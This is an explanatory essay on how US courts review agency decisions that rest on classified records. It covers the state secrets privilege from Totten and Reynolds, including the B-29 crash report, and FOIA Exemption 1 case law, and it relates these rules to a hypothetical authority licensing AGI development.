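# State secrets, classified agency records and judicial review, from Reynolds to an AGI authority

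## How courts review agencies and what classification changes

In the United States, a federal agency can revoke a licence, ban a product, freeze a bank account or bar a company from government contracts. Anyone harmed by such a decision can usually ask a federal court to review it under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The judge checks that the agency stayed within the powers Congress gave it and had adequate reasons, rather than deciding the matter afresh. To assess those reasons, the judge reads the administrative record, which contains the materials the agency relied on or considered in making its decision.

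All of this assumes that somebody outside the agency can read the record. Sometimes the agency's reasons lie in intelligence reports or weapons data that the government does not want the challenger, or even the judge, to see. American law deals with this in several ways. Judges developed the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Congress passed a number of statutes that let agencies show classified material to a judge in camera (in private) and ex parte (with the other side absent). In 1966 it also passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records and sue if the agency refuses, though agencies may withhold properly classified records.

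These rules developed separately, mostly around spies, military aircraft and terrorism suspects. They would matter a great deal to an AGI authority, a hypothetical public body that would be partly shielded from elected control and would run or license the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities).

### Judging an agency by its own reasons

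The administrative record owes much of its importance to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred stock while the company was being reorganised, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange it for stock in the new company. The Commission based its refusal on what it took to be settled judge-made rules about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rules did not justify the refusal. The Commission's lawyers also argued that the refusal made sense as policy in light of the Commission's long experience with reorganisations. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not given it when it made its decision.

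The Commission then reconsidered and reached the same result, but justified it with its own experience. The Court upheld the new decision in 1947. So *Chenery* limits how an agency may defend a decision more than it limits what the agency may decide. An agency that had a good reason but failed to give it loses, though it can usually try again. For the same reason, a court normally reviews the record as it stood on the day of the decision, and lawyers cannot fill the gaps with explanations written for the lawsuit.

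(An agency whose real reason is classified is in an awkward spot here. It can set the reason down in a document the challenger may not read, or it can publish a thinner reason and defend that one.)

Courts review an agency's reasons under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, named after words in section 706 of the APA. They usually take the test from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal road safety agency had dropped a rule that new cars must have automatic restraints, which meant either airbags or seatbelts that close around the passenger automatically. Carmakers planned to equip nearly all their cars with belts that people could detach and leave detached, and the agency concluded that it could no longer count on much gain in safety. Even if the agency was right about the belts, it had not explained why it did not simply require airbags, so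 the Court sent the decision back.

Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or reaches a result too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view. A judge may not overturn a decision merely because she would have chosen differently. The test is therefore fairly forgiving, and a challenger generally has to find a specific flaw, such as a study the agency overlooked or a number that contradicts its stated conclusion. Such flaws are hard to find when the record is classified and the challenger cannot read it.

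The litigation over the 2020 census, which was not classified, shows what a challenger can do with access to the record. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that he had added a question about citizenship because the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The states and groups suing him complained that the record was incomplete, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. Those pages and further evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from early on, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court found that the evidence could support asking the question, but it sent the decision back because the reason Ross gave was contrived. Little of the evidence against his stated reason was in the record that the department first filed. A judge reading only that record,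 with no challenger to point out what was missing, might well have let the decision stand.

### What courts decide for themselves since 2024

Agencies also have to interpret the statutes they work under, and for forty years courts often deferred to their readings. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The Court ended this in a pair of cases about a fisheries rule. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that the APA leaves questions of law to the courts' own judgment. An agency's reading no longer binds a judge, though it can still persuade one, particularly if the agency adopted it early and stuck to it.

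Roberts made clear that this change applies only to questions of law. He wrote that Section 706 "does mandate that judicial review of agency policymaking and factfinding be deferential", and he cited *State Farm* on the court's remaining task, which is to ensure that the agency engaged in reasoned decision-making.

This division matters for secret records because deference and secrecy both favour the agency on the same questions, those of fact and policy. Statutes are public, so a company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers can argue about the text without seeing a classified page, and since 2024 the judge has owed the agency's reading no deference. The company is much worse off on facts and policy, because the judge starts out inclined to accept the agency's view and the company cannot see the evidence it needs to change the judge's mind.

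The line between law and fact is less clear than this suggests, though, and the Supreme Court left at least two ways for a hidden record to affect a legal question. First, Congress sometimes delegates to an agency the power to define a term. One of the Court's examples is a statute on reporting defects at nuclear facilities, which applies to any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that phrase. Under such a statute, the judge sets the outer limits of the agency's power but must again ask whether the agency, within those limits, reasoned properly from its record. Second, the Court accepted that an agency's reading of a statute may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. If those facts are secret, the challenger again cannot see what it is arguing against.

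### Who classifies, and by what test

The executive branch initially decides what is secret. Presidents have set the general rules by executive order since Harry Truman in 1951, according to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA. The current version is President Obama's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), cited as Executive Order 13526.

An official can classify information under this order only if four conditions hold:

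1. The official has "original classification authority". The president, the vice president, and agency heads and other officials whom the president designates have it, and they can delegate it in writing.
2. The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories. These include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and foreign relations, but also scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.
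4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave".

Obama also barred officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. Officials are also not supposed to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to, but this rule creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

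Few people hold original classification authority. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), from the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that supervises the system, lists 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies: 694 for Top Secret, 963 for Secret and 4 for Confidential. Most documents become classified because they draw on material that is already classified. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises such material must carry its markings over into the new document, and needs no classification authority to do so. If an agency lawyer draws on a Secret report in a decision memo, the memo will therefore be partly Secret. Drafters must mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, should put a small amount of classified matter in a separate addendum. This matters for judicial review because an agency that has followed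 these rules can fairly easily hand over the rest of the document.

Officials may not follow these rules closely. Staff who mark documents often work from classification guides, which should state what is secret, at what level and why. In fiscal year 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found all but one deficient in some respect. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much to the user. Nine guides is a small sample, and some of the faults were formal, such as a missing signature. Still, the findings are some reason not to treat a classification stamp as proof that somebody considered the damage disclosure could do.

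The order still appears to be in force after seventeen years. Presidents Trump and Biden both kept it. The National Security Council staff began reviewing the classification rules in June 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of 2024. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), dated 28 May, treats structural reform as work still to be done and mentions no new order. In September 2026, Lauren Harper still described overclassification as one of the least addressed failures of modern government in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

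The government already classifies some of its work on AI. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that directs officials to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The framework for developers is voluntary, and Trump disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licensing, so for now a developer that disagrees with its designation may not have much to sue over. It would have far more to sue over if a licence depended on the same tests.

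### Who sees what

A classified document can come before a court in three quite different ways.

The government can try to keep the document out of the case altogether by claiming the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must assert it personally, and the court asks whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose matters that should stay secret for national security. The judge may look at the document before deciding but doesn't have to. Once a court accepts the claim, the protection is absolute, and no court can compel disclosure (Elsea and Liu, *The State Secrets Privilege*, 2022). Neither side can then use the document. Some cases continue without it and others end, and courts have differed a good deal over which should happen. In a 2011 case about a stealth aircraft contract, the Supreme Court refused relief to both the government and the contractors and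 left them where they were before anyone sued.

By contrast, an agency defending its own decision will often want the court to see the document, because under *Chenery* it can rely only on its own reasons and record. So it gives the judge a secret record, the part of the administrative record that the challenger does not see, and the judge may rule for the agency based on it. Congress has provided for something similar in surveillance cases. As Elsea and Liu note, parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act have judges review classified surveillance applications to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The worry is that nobody who sees the secret material has an interest in finding a mistake. The challenger may get an unclassified summary, or a lawyer with a security clearance may see more, but neither is automatic.

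In a FOIA suit, the requester seeks the document itself and need not have been harmed by any agency decision. The court decides whether the agency may withhold the record, not whether it acted reasonably. For a classified record, that depends on whether officials classified it properly under the executive order. According to the Department of Justice, it is not enough that an agency *could* have classified the information. However, courts require only a reasonable expectation that disclosure would cause harm, and they accept that any such prediction is somewhat speculative.

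| | State secrets privilege | Secret record | FOIA suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the challenger wants | A ruling on some other claim, such as a breach of contract or an injury | A ruling that the agency's decision was unlawful | The document |
| What the judge sees | Often only the government's written claim; sometimes the document | The document | Usually the agency's description; sometimes the document |
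| What the challenger sees | The public part of the claim | The unclassified part of the record, perhaps with a summary | The agency's public description, and any part it releases |
| Use of the document in deciding the case | Neither side may rely on it | The government relies on it and the challenger cannot answer it | The judge may read it, but only to decide whether it can stay secret |
| If the challenger wins | The claim goes forward, or the court grants relief, with or without the document | The court normally sets the decision aside or sends it back | The document becomes public, and the agency's decision stands |

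An AGI authority would raise all three issues. Developers it turned down would sue over decisions based on classified tests of what their models can do. The authority would either show those tests to the judge alone or, if a suit threatened to expose them, claim the state secrets privilege. Journalists, researchers and rival companies would request the same tests under FOIA, since elected officials would have less control over the authority than over an ordinary agency.

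## The state secrets privilege from Totten to Reynolds, 1876 to 1953

The government's power to keep a secret out of court altogether goes back to a dispute over a spy's wages. In July 1861, a few months into the Civil War, William Lloyd agreed with President Lincoln to travel through the Confederacy, count troops, obtain plans of forts and report back, for $200 a month. After Lloyd died, Enoch Totten, who administered his estate, sued for the wages, which came to more than $9,000. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, found that Lloyd had stayed behind Confederate lines for the whole war and sent Lincoln information, and that the government had repaid only his expenses.

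The judges of the Court of Claims split evenly on whether a president could bind the government to a contract with a spy, and they dismissed the claim. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), Justice Stephen Field accepted that Lincoln could hire spies and have them paid from a fund under his control, but he objected to the lawsuit itself.

Field argued that both men must have understood that neither would ever speak of the contract, so a spy who sued on it in open court would be breaking it. He also argued from public policy. Courts already refused to hear suits that would inevitably expose what a penitent had told a priest or a patient had told a doctor. He thought contracts for secret services deserved even more protection, because their very existence was supposed to be secret. An underpaid spy would have to ask for more money from the officials who ran the secret fund.

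Under this rule, known as the Totten bar, a judge dismisses a suit at the outset, without reaching the evidence, when its very subject is a secret. There can't have been much left to protect in Lloyd's own case, since he and Lincoln were dead, the Confederacy was gone, and Field's published opinion set out the terms of the contract. The rule protects the government's ability to hire future spies. The argument from the contract covers only people who agreed to secrecy, but the argument from public policy has no obvious limit. The Supreme Court returned to *Totten* in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) and *General Dynamics* (2011).

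### The crash at Waycross

American courts heard few cases about military secrets over the next seventy years. The case that produced the modern privilege began on 6 October 1948, when an Air Force B-29 bomber left Robins Air Force Base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. It carried nine crew and four civilian observers. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, in the same state, killing six of the crew and three of the civilians, who were engineers for private contractors.

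The engineers' widows sued in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for negligence in the same way as a private individual. They did not know why the plane had crashed, and the Air Force held nearly all the evidence. Their lawyer, Charles Biddle, sent the government 31 written questions. Asked to describe the engine trouble in detail, it replied only that the manifold pressure in engine one had dropped to 23 inches at around 19,000 feet. Biddle also asked whether the Air Force had prescribed changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating and reduce the risk of fire, and the government answered no. Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress and one of the privilege's leading critics, recounts this exchange in *The State Secrets Privilege* (2007).

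The widows then asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The government at first refused without mentioning military secrets. In January 1950 it relied on hearsay rules and a "housekeeping" statute that lets department heads regulate the custody of their papers. Judge William Kirkpatrick ordered the government to produce the documents. He didn't think questioning the survivors would be enough, because they were under military authority and would have to remember events from more than 18 months before. Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter replied in July that releasing accident reports would harm flying safety.

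The government added military secrecy to its arguments only at a hearing on 9 August. Finletter's formal claim of privilege still dealt mainly with safety investigations, in which airmen might speak less freely if their statements could end up in court. But he also objected that the plane had been carrying confidential equipment on a confidential mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security. He offered to produce the three survivors, at government expense, to testify about anything unclassified.

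Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show the documents to him alone, so that he could decide what was privileged. The government refused. In October he ruled that, for the purposes of the case, the Air Force had been negligent. After a hearing on damages, he awarded the widows $225,000 in total.

People often call Kirkpatrick's ruling a default judgment. The government made a similar argument on appeal, because a federal rule barred default judgments against the United States unless the claimant proved the case. Judge Albert Maris (1951), in *Reynolds v. United States*, rejected the argument because the government had answered the suit and defended it vigorously, and Kirkpatrick had treated only one issue as settled, because the government withheld the evidence on it.

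Maris, writing for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, accepted that military secrets were privileged. But he held that a judge, not the Air Force, had to decide whether a document contained any, after reading it in camera. The government could keep the document from the judge, but it would then lose the issue, much as a prosecutor must choose between revealing evidence and dropping the charge. Maris worried that it was "but a small step" from the government's broader claim to withholding records because they might embarrass officials.

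### The test in Reynolds

In the Supreme Court, the government mainly argued that department heads could withhold any document from judges if they thought the public interest required it. The widows replied that Congress had given up any such power in the Tort Claims Act. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the majority avoided both arguments and decided the case on the narrower ground of military secrets, to which the government had devoted only a few pages of its brief. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote for six justices. Hugo Black, Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson dissented in a single sentence, substantially for the reasons Maris had given.

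Vinson said that American courts had little experience with the privilege, but he thought its principles were clear. Courts now apply them roughly as follows.

1. The privilege belongs to the government. A private party can neither claim it nor waive it, so a defence contractor cannot invoke it to protect itself.
2. The head of the department that controls the matter must make a formal claim, after personally considering it.
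3. The judge decides whether the claim is appropriate, without forcing disclosure of the thing the privilege is meant to protect. She asks whether all the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters which should stay secret for national security.
4. The judge looks harder at the claim when the litigant has a strong need for the evidence. When the need is doubtful, a formal claim in circumstances like those of *Reynolds* is enough.
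5. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the claim succeeds. Even "the most compelling necessity" cannot overcome it.

At the fourth step, a widow's need for compensation affects how closely the judge examines the claim of privilege. Vinson ruled out a balancing test, so once the judge accepts the claim, that need cannot outweigh even a minor secret.

Applied to the crash, the test favoured the government at every point. Vinson took notice that the country was vigorously preparing its defences, that air power was among its most potent weapons, and that new electronic devices made air power more effective and had to stay secret to be of full use. The plane had gone up to test such devices, so there was a reasonable danger that the accident report would refer to them. As for need, the widows had turned down the chance to question the surviving crew. Nothing suggested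 that the electronic equipment had caused the crash, so Vinson thought they should be able to prove the cause without touching on any secret. (Kirkpatrick and Maris had both considered the offer of the survivors and found it inadequate.)

Vinson also rejected the comparison with criminal cases. He reasoned that a government that prosecutes someone has a duty to see justice done and can't fairly withhold what might help the defence. In the widows' suit the government was the defendant, and it had consented to be sued only on certain terms.

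The Court sent the case back to Kirkpatrick for further proceedings. The widows' lawyers apparently then questioned the surviving crew. In June 1953 the widows settled for $170,000, about 75% of the original award, without any judge having read the accident report.

### Judging a document unseen

Vinson said that control over the evidence "cannot be abdicated to the caprice of executive officers". Yet he let the government win without showing the report to anyone outside the executive branch. The obvious objection is that this is circular, because a judge must read a document to tell whether it is dangerous, but may not read it if it is.

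Vinson addressed this difficulty by analogy with the right against self-incrimination. A witness may refuse to answer a question if the answer might help to convict him. Making him reveal the answer to prove this would destroy the right, but simply taking his word would invite abuse. Courts had settled on a compromise in which the judge considers the question and its setting, and accepts the refusal if she can see how an answer might be dangerous. Vinson wanted "some like formula of compromise" for military secrets.

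The analogy to the right against self-incrimination is imperfect. A witness who tells the judge his answer has already given up what the right protects, because the judge belongs to the state that might punish him, whereas a military secret that one judge reads in chambers is still secret from foreign governments. Maris had cited John Henry Wigmore, author of the leading treatise on evidence, who asked why every subordinate in a department could be trusted with the secret when the judge could not. Vinson did not explain how a private reading would endanger security.

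A judge can sometimes tell that a document is sensitive without reading it. Vinson drew on a British case from 1942, *Duncan v. Cammell, Laird & Co.*, in which the disputed papers included the plans of a submarine, which are plainly sensitive. An accident report is harder to judge by its title. Vinson reasoned that this one would probably mention the equipment because the purpose of the flight was to test it. But he also thought that the equipment had no apparent connection with the crash, in which case one would expect the investigators to have written little about it. Without reading the report, no one could tell whether the secret passages could be removed and the rest released.

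The litigant's need is just as hard to assess. The widows had never seen the report, yet they had to show that the survivors' testimony could not replace it.

In Vinson's defence, he refused only to require judges to read disputed documents automatically in every case; he did not forbid them to do so. The Department of Justice's brief in *Herring v. United States* (2006) points out that if the survivors had failed to explain the crash, the widows could have gone back to Kirkpatrick with a stronger showing of need, and he might have probed further. The objection is therefore strongest where the need looks weak, because the judge then accepts the claim on the surrounding facts alone.

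A judge who reads the document can check some things without expertise, such as whether it mentions the secret equipment at all. In *Cresmer v. United States* (1949), a case Fisher describes, a judge read the Navy's report on an air crash, found no military secret in it and ordered the Navy to release it. Another defence of not reading the document is that a judge can't know which harmless-looking detail would interest a foreign spy. This has some force, but a judge who can't recognise a danger in the document would hardly be better at recognising it from a description, and would have to take the department's word.

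### What the accident report contained

Albert Palya, one of the engineers, left a seven-week-old daughter, Judith Loether. In February 2000 she typed "B29 + accident" into a search engine and found a man selling old Air Force accident reports, which had been open to the public since 1996. She paid $63 for 220 pages and 15 photographs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* (2004). She had hoped to learn about her father's secret work and was disappointed to find almost nothing about it.

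She found a series of mistakes instead. In her testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Judith Loether* (2008), she said the pilot shut down engine four while engine one was burning. The co-pilot mistakenly thought he had restarted engine four. The flight engineer, who was supposed to cut the fuel to engine one, cut it to engine two, leaving the bomber flying on one engine out of four. Mechanics had also never fitted a heat shield meant to prevent fires. According to *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B 29 crash*, an online encyclopedia article, the investigators could not establish for certain what started the fire, but they suspected breaks in an exhaust part and thought that failure to follow technical orders might have made it worse.

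Those technical orders matter because the government had told Biddle that it had prescribed no engine changes to reduce the risk of fire. Fisher concludes that the report proved this answer false. The issue might well have decided the widows' case.

The report did contain a few facts about the mission. The investigators named the 3150th Electronics Squadron, described its work as an electronics project, and noted that it needed aircraft able to drop bombs and operate at 20,000 feet or above. They also mentioned removing secret equipment from the crash site but did not describe how it worked.

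### The families return to court

In February 2003 the surviving widow, Patricia Herring (formerly Reynolds), and the other families asked the Supreme Court to correct its judgment through a writ of error *coram nobis*, a rare order for fixing an error in a court's earlier proceedings. They wanted the $55,000 difference between the award and the settlement, which they put at about $1.14 million with interest. In June the Court denied the request in one sentence. The families then sued in the federal district court in Philadelphia, alleging that the Air Force had committed fraud on the court. The judge dismissed the suit in 2004, and the families appealed.

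In *Herring v. United States* (2005), Judge Ruggero Aldisert upheld the dismissal for a unanimous panel that included Samuel Alito, now a Supreme Court justice. Aldisert set a very high standard because the families were trying to undo a settlement that had stood for fifty years. They had to show that an officer of the court had committed an intentional fraud, directed at the court itself, that actually deceived it. Because they accused Finletter and Harmon of lying under oath, they also had to show that the men's statements had no reasonable truthful interpretation.

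The case then depended on the word "its" in Finletter's statement that the plane carried confidential equipment and that "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The families took "its" to mean the equipment's, which would make the claim false, because the report did not explain the equipment. Aldisert thought "its" more naturally meant the airplane's. Finletter would then have been claiming privilege over the workings of the B-29, which the report did discuss. The widows' own lawyers had read the word this way in their Supreme Court brief, which weakened the families' argument.

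Aldisert therefore never decided whether the report contained military secrets. He suggested in a footnote that if he had to decide, he would defer somewhat to the government, because it was nearly impossible to know what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 1 May 2006, with Alito taking no part.

His reading of the claim fits awkwardly with Vinson's opinion, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Security or coverup?* (2006) pointed out. Vinson found a danger to the secret electronic equipment but said that the widows could prove the cause of the crash without touching on military secrets. If the workings of the bomber were themselves secret, it is hard to see how they could have explained an engine fire. The Department of Justice partly answered this by saying it knew of no sign that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified,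 so the survivors could have discussed the fire even if they could not discuss every technical detail.

### Abuse, or details that mattered in 1953?

Critics such as Fisher and Loether believe the government was hiding its negligence. The order of events supports them, since the Air Force raised military secrecy only after Kirkpatrick had rejected its other grounds. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing B-29 Superfortress 45-21866*, a database entry, lists the report's marking as "Restricted", a grade below Secret and Confidential that no longer exists. Newspapers had also already reported that the plane was carrying secret equipment.

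The government's defenders argue that the report looks harmless only in hindsight. The flight was connected with Project Banshee, which aimed to build a pilotless guided weapon, and the government feared that small details might help a foreign power discover it. The district judge in *Herring* added that the report described faults in the B-29 and how to fix them, which could have helped the Soviet Union. The Department of Justice also doubted that officials would have lied to create a military secrets privilege when they were mainly arguing in 1953 for a much broader power.

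Neither set of details was very sensitive. The *Los Angeles Times* notes that the Air Force had flown a drone over Washington in January 1947 with journalists on board, so the general idea of remote-controlled bombers was public. There was a stronger reason to keep the faults secret. The Soviet Union already knew a great deal about the B-29 because it had built its own copy, but information on preventing engine fires might have helped it improve that copy.

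The evidence does not establish that Finletter and Harmon lied about the danger, especially since "reasonable danger" is a low standard. The false answer about the engines is more troubling. A judge who compared that answer with the report would have had good reason to suspect that the government was withholding it for more than one purpose. He could have considered releasing the pages about maintenance and crew error while withholding the lines about the mission.

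Defending the government in 2003, Solicitor General Theodore Olson told the Supreme Court that the Air Force had never stated that these particular papers contained military secrets, and that Finletter was legitimately worried about what Air Force papers might reveal. That may clear Finletter of lying, but a general worry about a class of papers falls well short of what Vinson required. Vinson said the department head must consider the matter personally, and he quoted the British rule that a minister should have seen the documents and formed his own view of them.

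Lawyers disagree about whether any of this weakens *Reynolds* as a precedent. Kate Martin of the Center for National Security Studies told the *Los Angeles Times* that it does not, because courts often decide cases on facts that later prove wrong and the legal rule survives. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, replied in effect that this rule was different, because the Court had used the facts of the case to show that the government could be trusted. Martin is right about the law, since judges still apply the test, and the justices argued over its meaning again in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Turley's point bears more on how a judge should use the discretion Vinson left her, particularly in deciding whether to ask to see the document.

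## Classified records under the Freedom of Information Act since 1966

Under FOIA, Congress decided how closely judges should examine a claim of secrecy, a choice judges had made for themselves in *Reynolds*. Congress asked for closer scrutiny than judges have generally been willing to apply.

President Lyndon Johnson signed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 4 July 1966. Until then, the Administrative Procedure Act had let agencies withhold records "for good cause found", and only people "properly and directly concerned" had a right to see the rest. FOIA opened records to anyone, for any reason. An agency that refuses a request must prove to a court that the record falls within one of nine exemptions. The judge decides this *de novo*, without presuming that the agency was right. On paper, this gives agencies much less deference than arbitrary-and-capricious review does.

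Exemption 1 originally covered matters "specifically required by Executive order to be kept secret" in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Congress did not explain what a judge could decide afresh once an official had classified a document.

### *EPA v. Mink* and the reply from Congress

In July 1971 a newspaper reported that President Nixon had received conflicting advice about an underground nuclear test planned for Amchitka Island in Alaska. Patsy Mink, a congresswoman from Hawaii, asked for the reports. When the administration refused, she and 32 colleagues sued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told the trial judge to read the documents privately (in camera) and release whatever he could separate from the secrets. The government carried out the test that November, while the case was pending.

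The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *EPA v. Mink* (1973), by five votes to three. Justice Byron White held that under Exemption 1 a judge could check only whether officials had classified the document under an executive order, which an affidavit could settle. The judge could not ask whether the classification was sound or read the document to pick out harmless parts. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but blamed Congress for leaving no way to question a decision to classify, "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt that decision might have been".

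This left FOIA requesters worse off than the widows in *Reynolds*, which allowed a judge to read the document.

White had noted that Congress could change the rule, and it passed a bill to do so the following year, during Watergate. President Ford vetoed the bill in October 1974. He objected that judges with no particular expertise would make classification decisions, and proposed that they instead uphold any classification with a reasonable basis. Congress overrode the veto in November, by 371 to 31 in the House and 65 to 27 in the Senate.

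Since then, Exemption 1 has protected a record only if it meets the criteria of an executive order and is "in fact properly classified" under that order. Congress also allowed judges to read any withheld record in camera and required agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

Congress was less clear about how far a judge should trust the agency. The Senate had removed from its own bill a clause resembling Ford's reasonable-basis test, which suggests it wanted a stricter one. But the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills wrote in its report that it expected courts to give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit about a record's classified status. Although Congress did not put those words into the Act's provisions on classified records, courts have relied on them ever since, and most of the argument about Exemption 1 is about how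 much weight is "substantial".

### Describing a record without revealing it

A judge who is free to question a classification still needs someone to point out what might be wrong with it, and the requester can't do that without having seen the record. The D.C. Circuit addressed this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a few months after *Mink*, although the case did not involve national security. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, wanted the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The Commission withheld them, saying only in general terms that they were exempt.

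Judge Malcolm Wilkey thought the adversarial process was distorted because only the agency knew what was in the documents. The agency had little reason to be precise, and the judge would have to read a mass of paper with no help from the other side. He required the agency to itemise what it was withholding and match each item to the exemption it claimed. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. An entry typically gives a document's date, author, recipient, length and general subject, with the exemption and the reason for it.

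An index can expose some mistakes. If an agency claims that a document was part of the discussion before a decision, but the index dates it after the decision, the requester can point that out. An index is less useful for challenging a prediction of harm, because the agency usually cannot describe the danger in detail without revealing the secret.

Sometimes an agency won't admit that it has any records to index. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its attempts to persuade news organisations not to report on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976) the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency could give this answer, now known as a Glomar response, when the existence of records would itself be secret.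 But the agency must explain its position in public as fully as it can, so that the requester can contest it, before the judge examines any secret affidavit.

Agencies can lose on this point when their own officials have discussed the subject publicly. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected a Glomar response to a request about drone strikes because public statements by President Obama and his senior advisers had made it implausible that the CIA had no interest in the subject. The ruling had little practical effect, since the CIA acknowledged that it had records but withheld nearly all of them, and the courts upheld the withholding.

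In *Ray v. Turner* (1978), the D.C. Circuit also had to decide when a judge should read the records herself. Two journalists, Ellen Ray and William Schaap, had asked for the CIA's files on them. The agency's affidavits grouped several exemptions together without making clear which applied to which passage. The court sent the case back and held that a judge may read a document in camera without evidence of bad faith, on the basis of "an uneasiness", a doubt she wants to settle before she takes responsibility for the decision.

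In a long separate opinion, Judge Skelly Wright warned that too much deference would undo what Congress had done in 1974. The court as a whole was more cautious. It let trial judges decide whether to read the records privately, but told them to consider the agency's affidavits first. A judge who felt no uneasiness could therefore decide the whole case on the affidavits.

### The present test

Most national security cases under FOIA reach the D.C. Circuit, and its later decisions, such as *Larson v. Department of State* (2009), set out the steps that a judge now follows:

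1. She decides afresh whether the record is exempt, and the agency has the burden of proof.
2. The agency files an affidavit from an official with knowledge of the classification. The official must describe with reasonable specificity what the agency is withholding and what harm would follow from disclosure.
3. The judge gives the affidavit substantial weight, unless other evidence contradicts it or there are signs of bad faith.
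4. She asks whether the predicted harm appears "logical" or "plausible".
5. If the record is exempt, she considers whether the agency could reasonably release some of it.

The first and fourth steps are somewhat inconsistent. A judge reviewing a prediction of harm afresh would ask whether she believed it, but under the fourth step she asks only whether a sensible official could. Many predictions are plausible without being likely. Congress overrode Ford's veto in 1974, but the courts now apply a rule close to the one he wanted.

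Defenders of the courts' approach usually make the same argument as for *Reynolds*, that a judge can't know which harmless-looking detail would help a foreign government. That is a good reason to listen to an intelligence officer on what an adversary could do with a technical detail, but it has little bearing on whether an official followed the classification rules, whether the agency has already published the information, or whether a page contains harmless paragraphs.

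Agencies can often withhold records under Exemption 3 instead of Exemption 1. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute allows or requires them to withhold, and agencies using it need not show that the information is properly classified. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court read one such statute to give the director of central intelligence very broad power to protect intelligence sources. The case concerned the universities and researchers behind the CIA's behavioural experiments of the 1950s and 1960s.

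### One page about trade

A dispute over a single page shows how much depends on the word "plausible". In 2000 the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, asked the Office of the United States Trade Representative for papers on a proposed free trade area of 34 countries in the Americas, and in 2001 it sued. The negotiations later collapsed, and the parties eventually settled everything except one page.

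On that page the American negotiators had explained how they understood the phrase "in like circumstances", which trade and investment agreements often use to decide when a country must treat a foreign investor as well as it treats its own. They had already shown the page to the other governments in the talks.

The Trade Representative gave two main reasons for keeping it secret. The countries had agreed to keep their negotiating papers confidential, so publication might make them trust the United States less. Publication could also limit American negotiators in later talks, because other governments could hold the United States to its earlier reading of the phrase.

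In February 2012 Judge Richard Roberts found neither reason convincing enough and ordered the agency to release the page. He reasoned that release would reveal the United States' own position, not another country's confidential information. The United States had taken that position in talks that failed, and he did not see why it would be bound by it.

The D.C. Circuit reversed Roberts in June 2013. Judge Raymond Randolph relied on the danger to future negotiations. He wrote that courts are "in an extremely poor position to second-guess" the Trade Representative's predictions on such matters, and that Roberts had second-guessed them.

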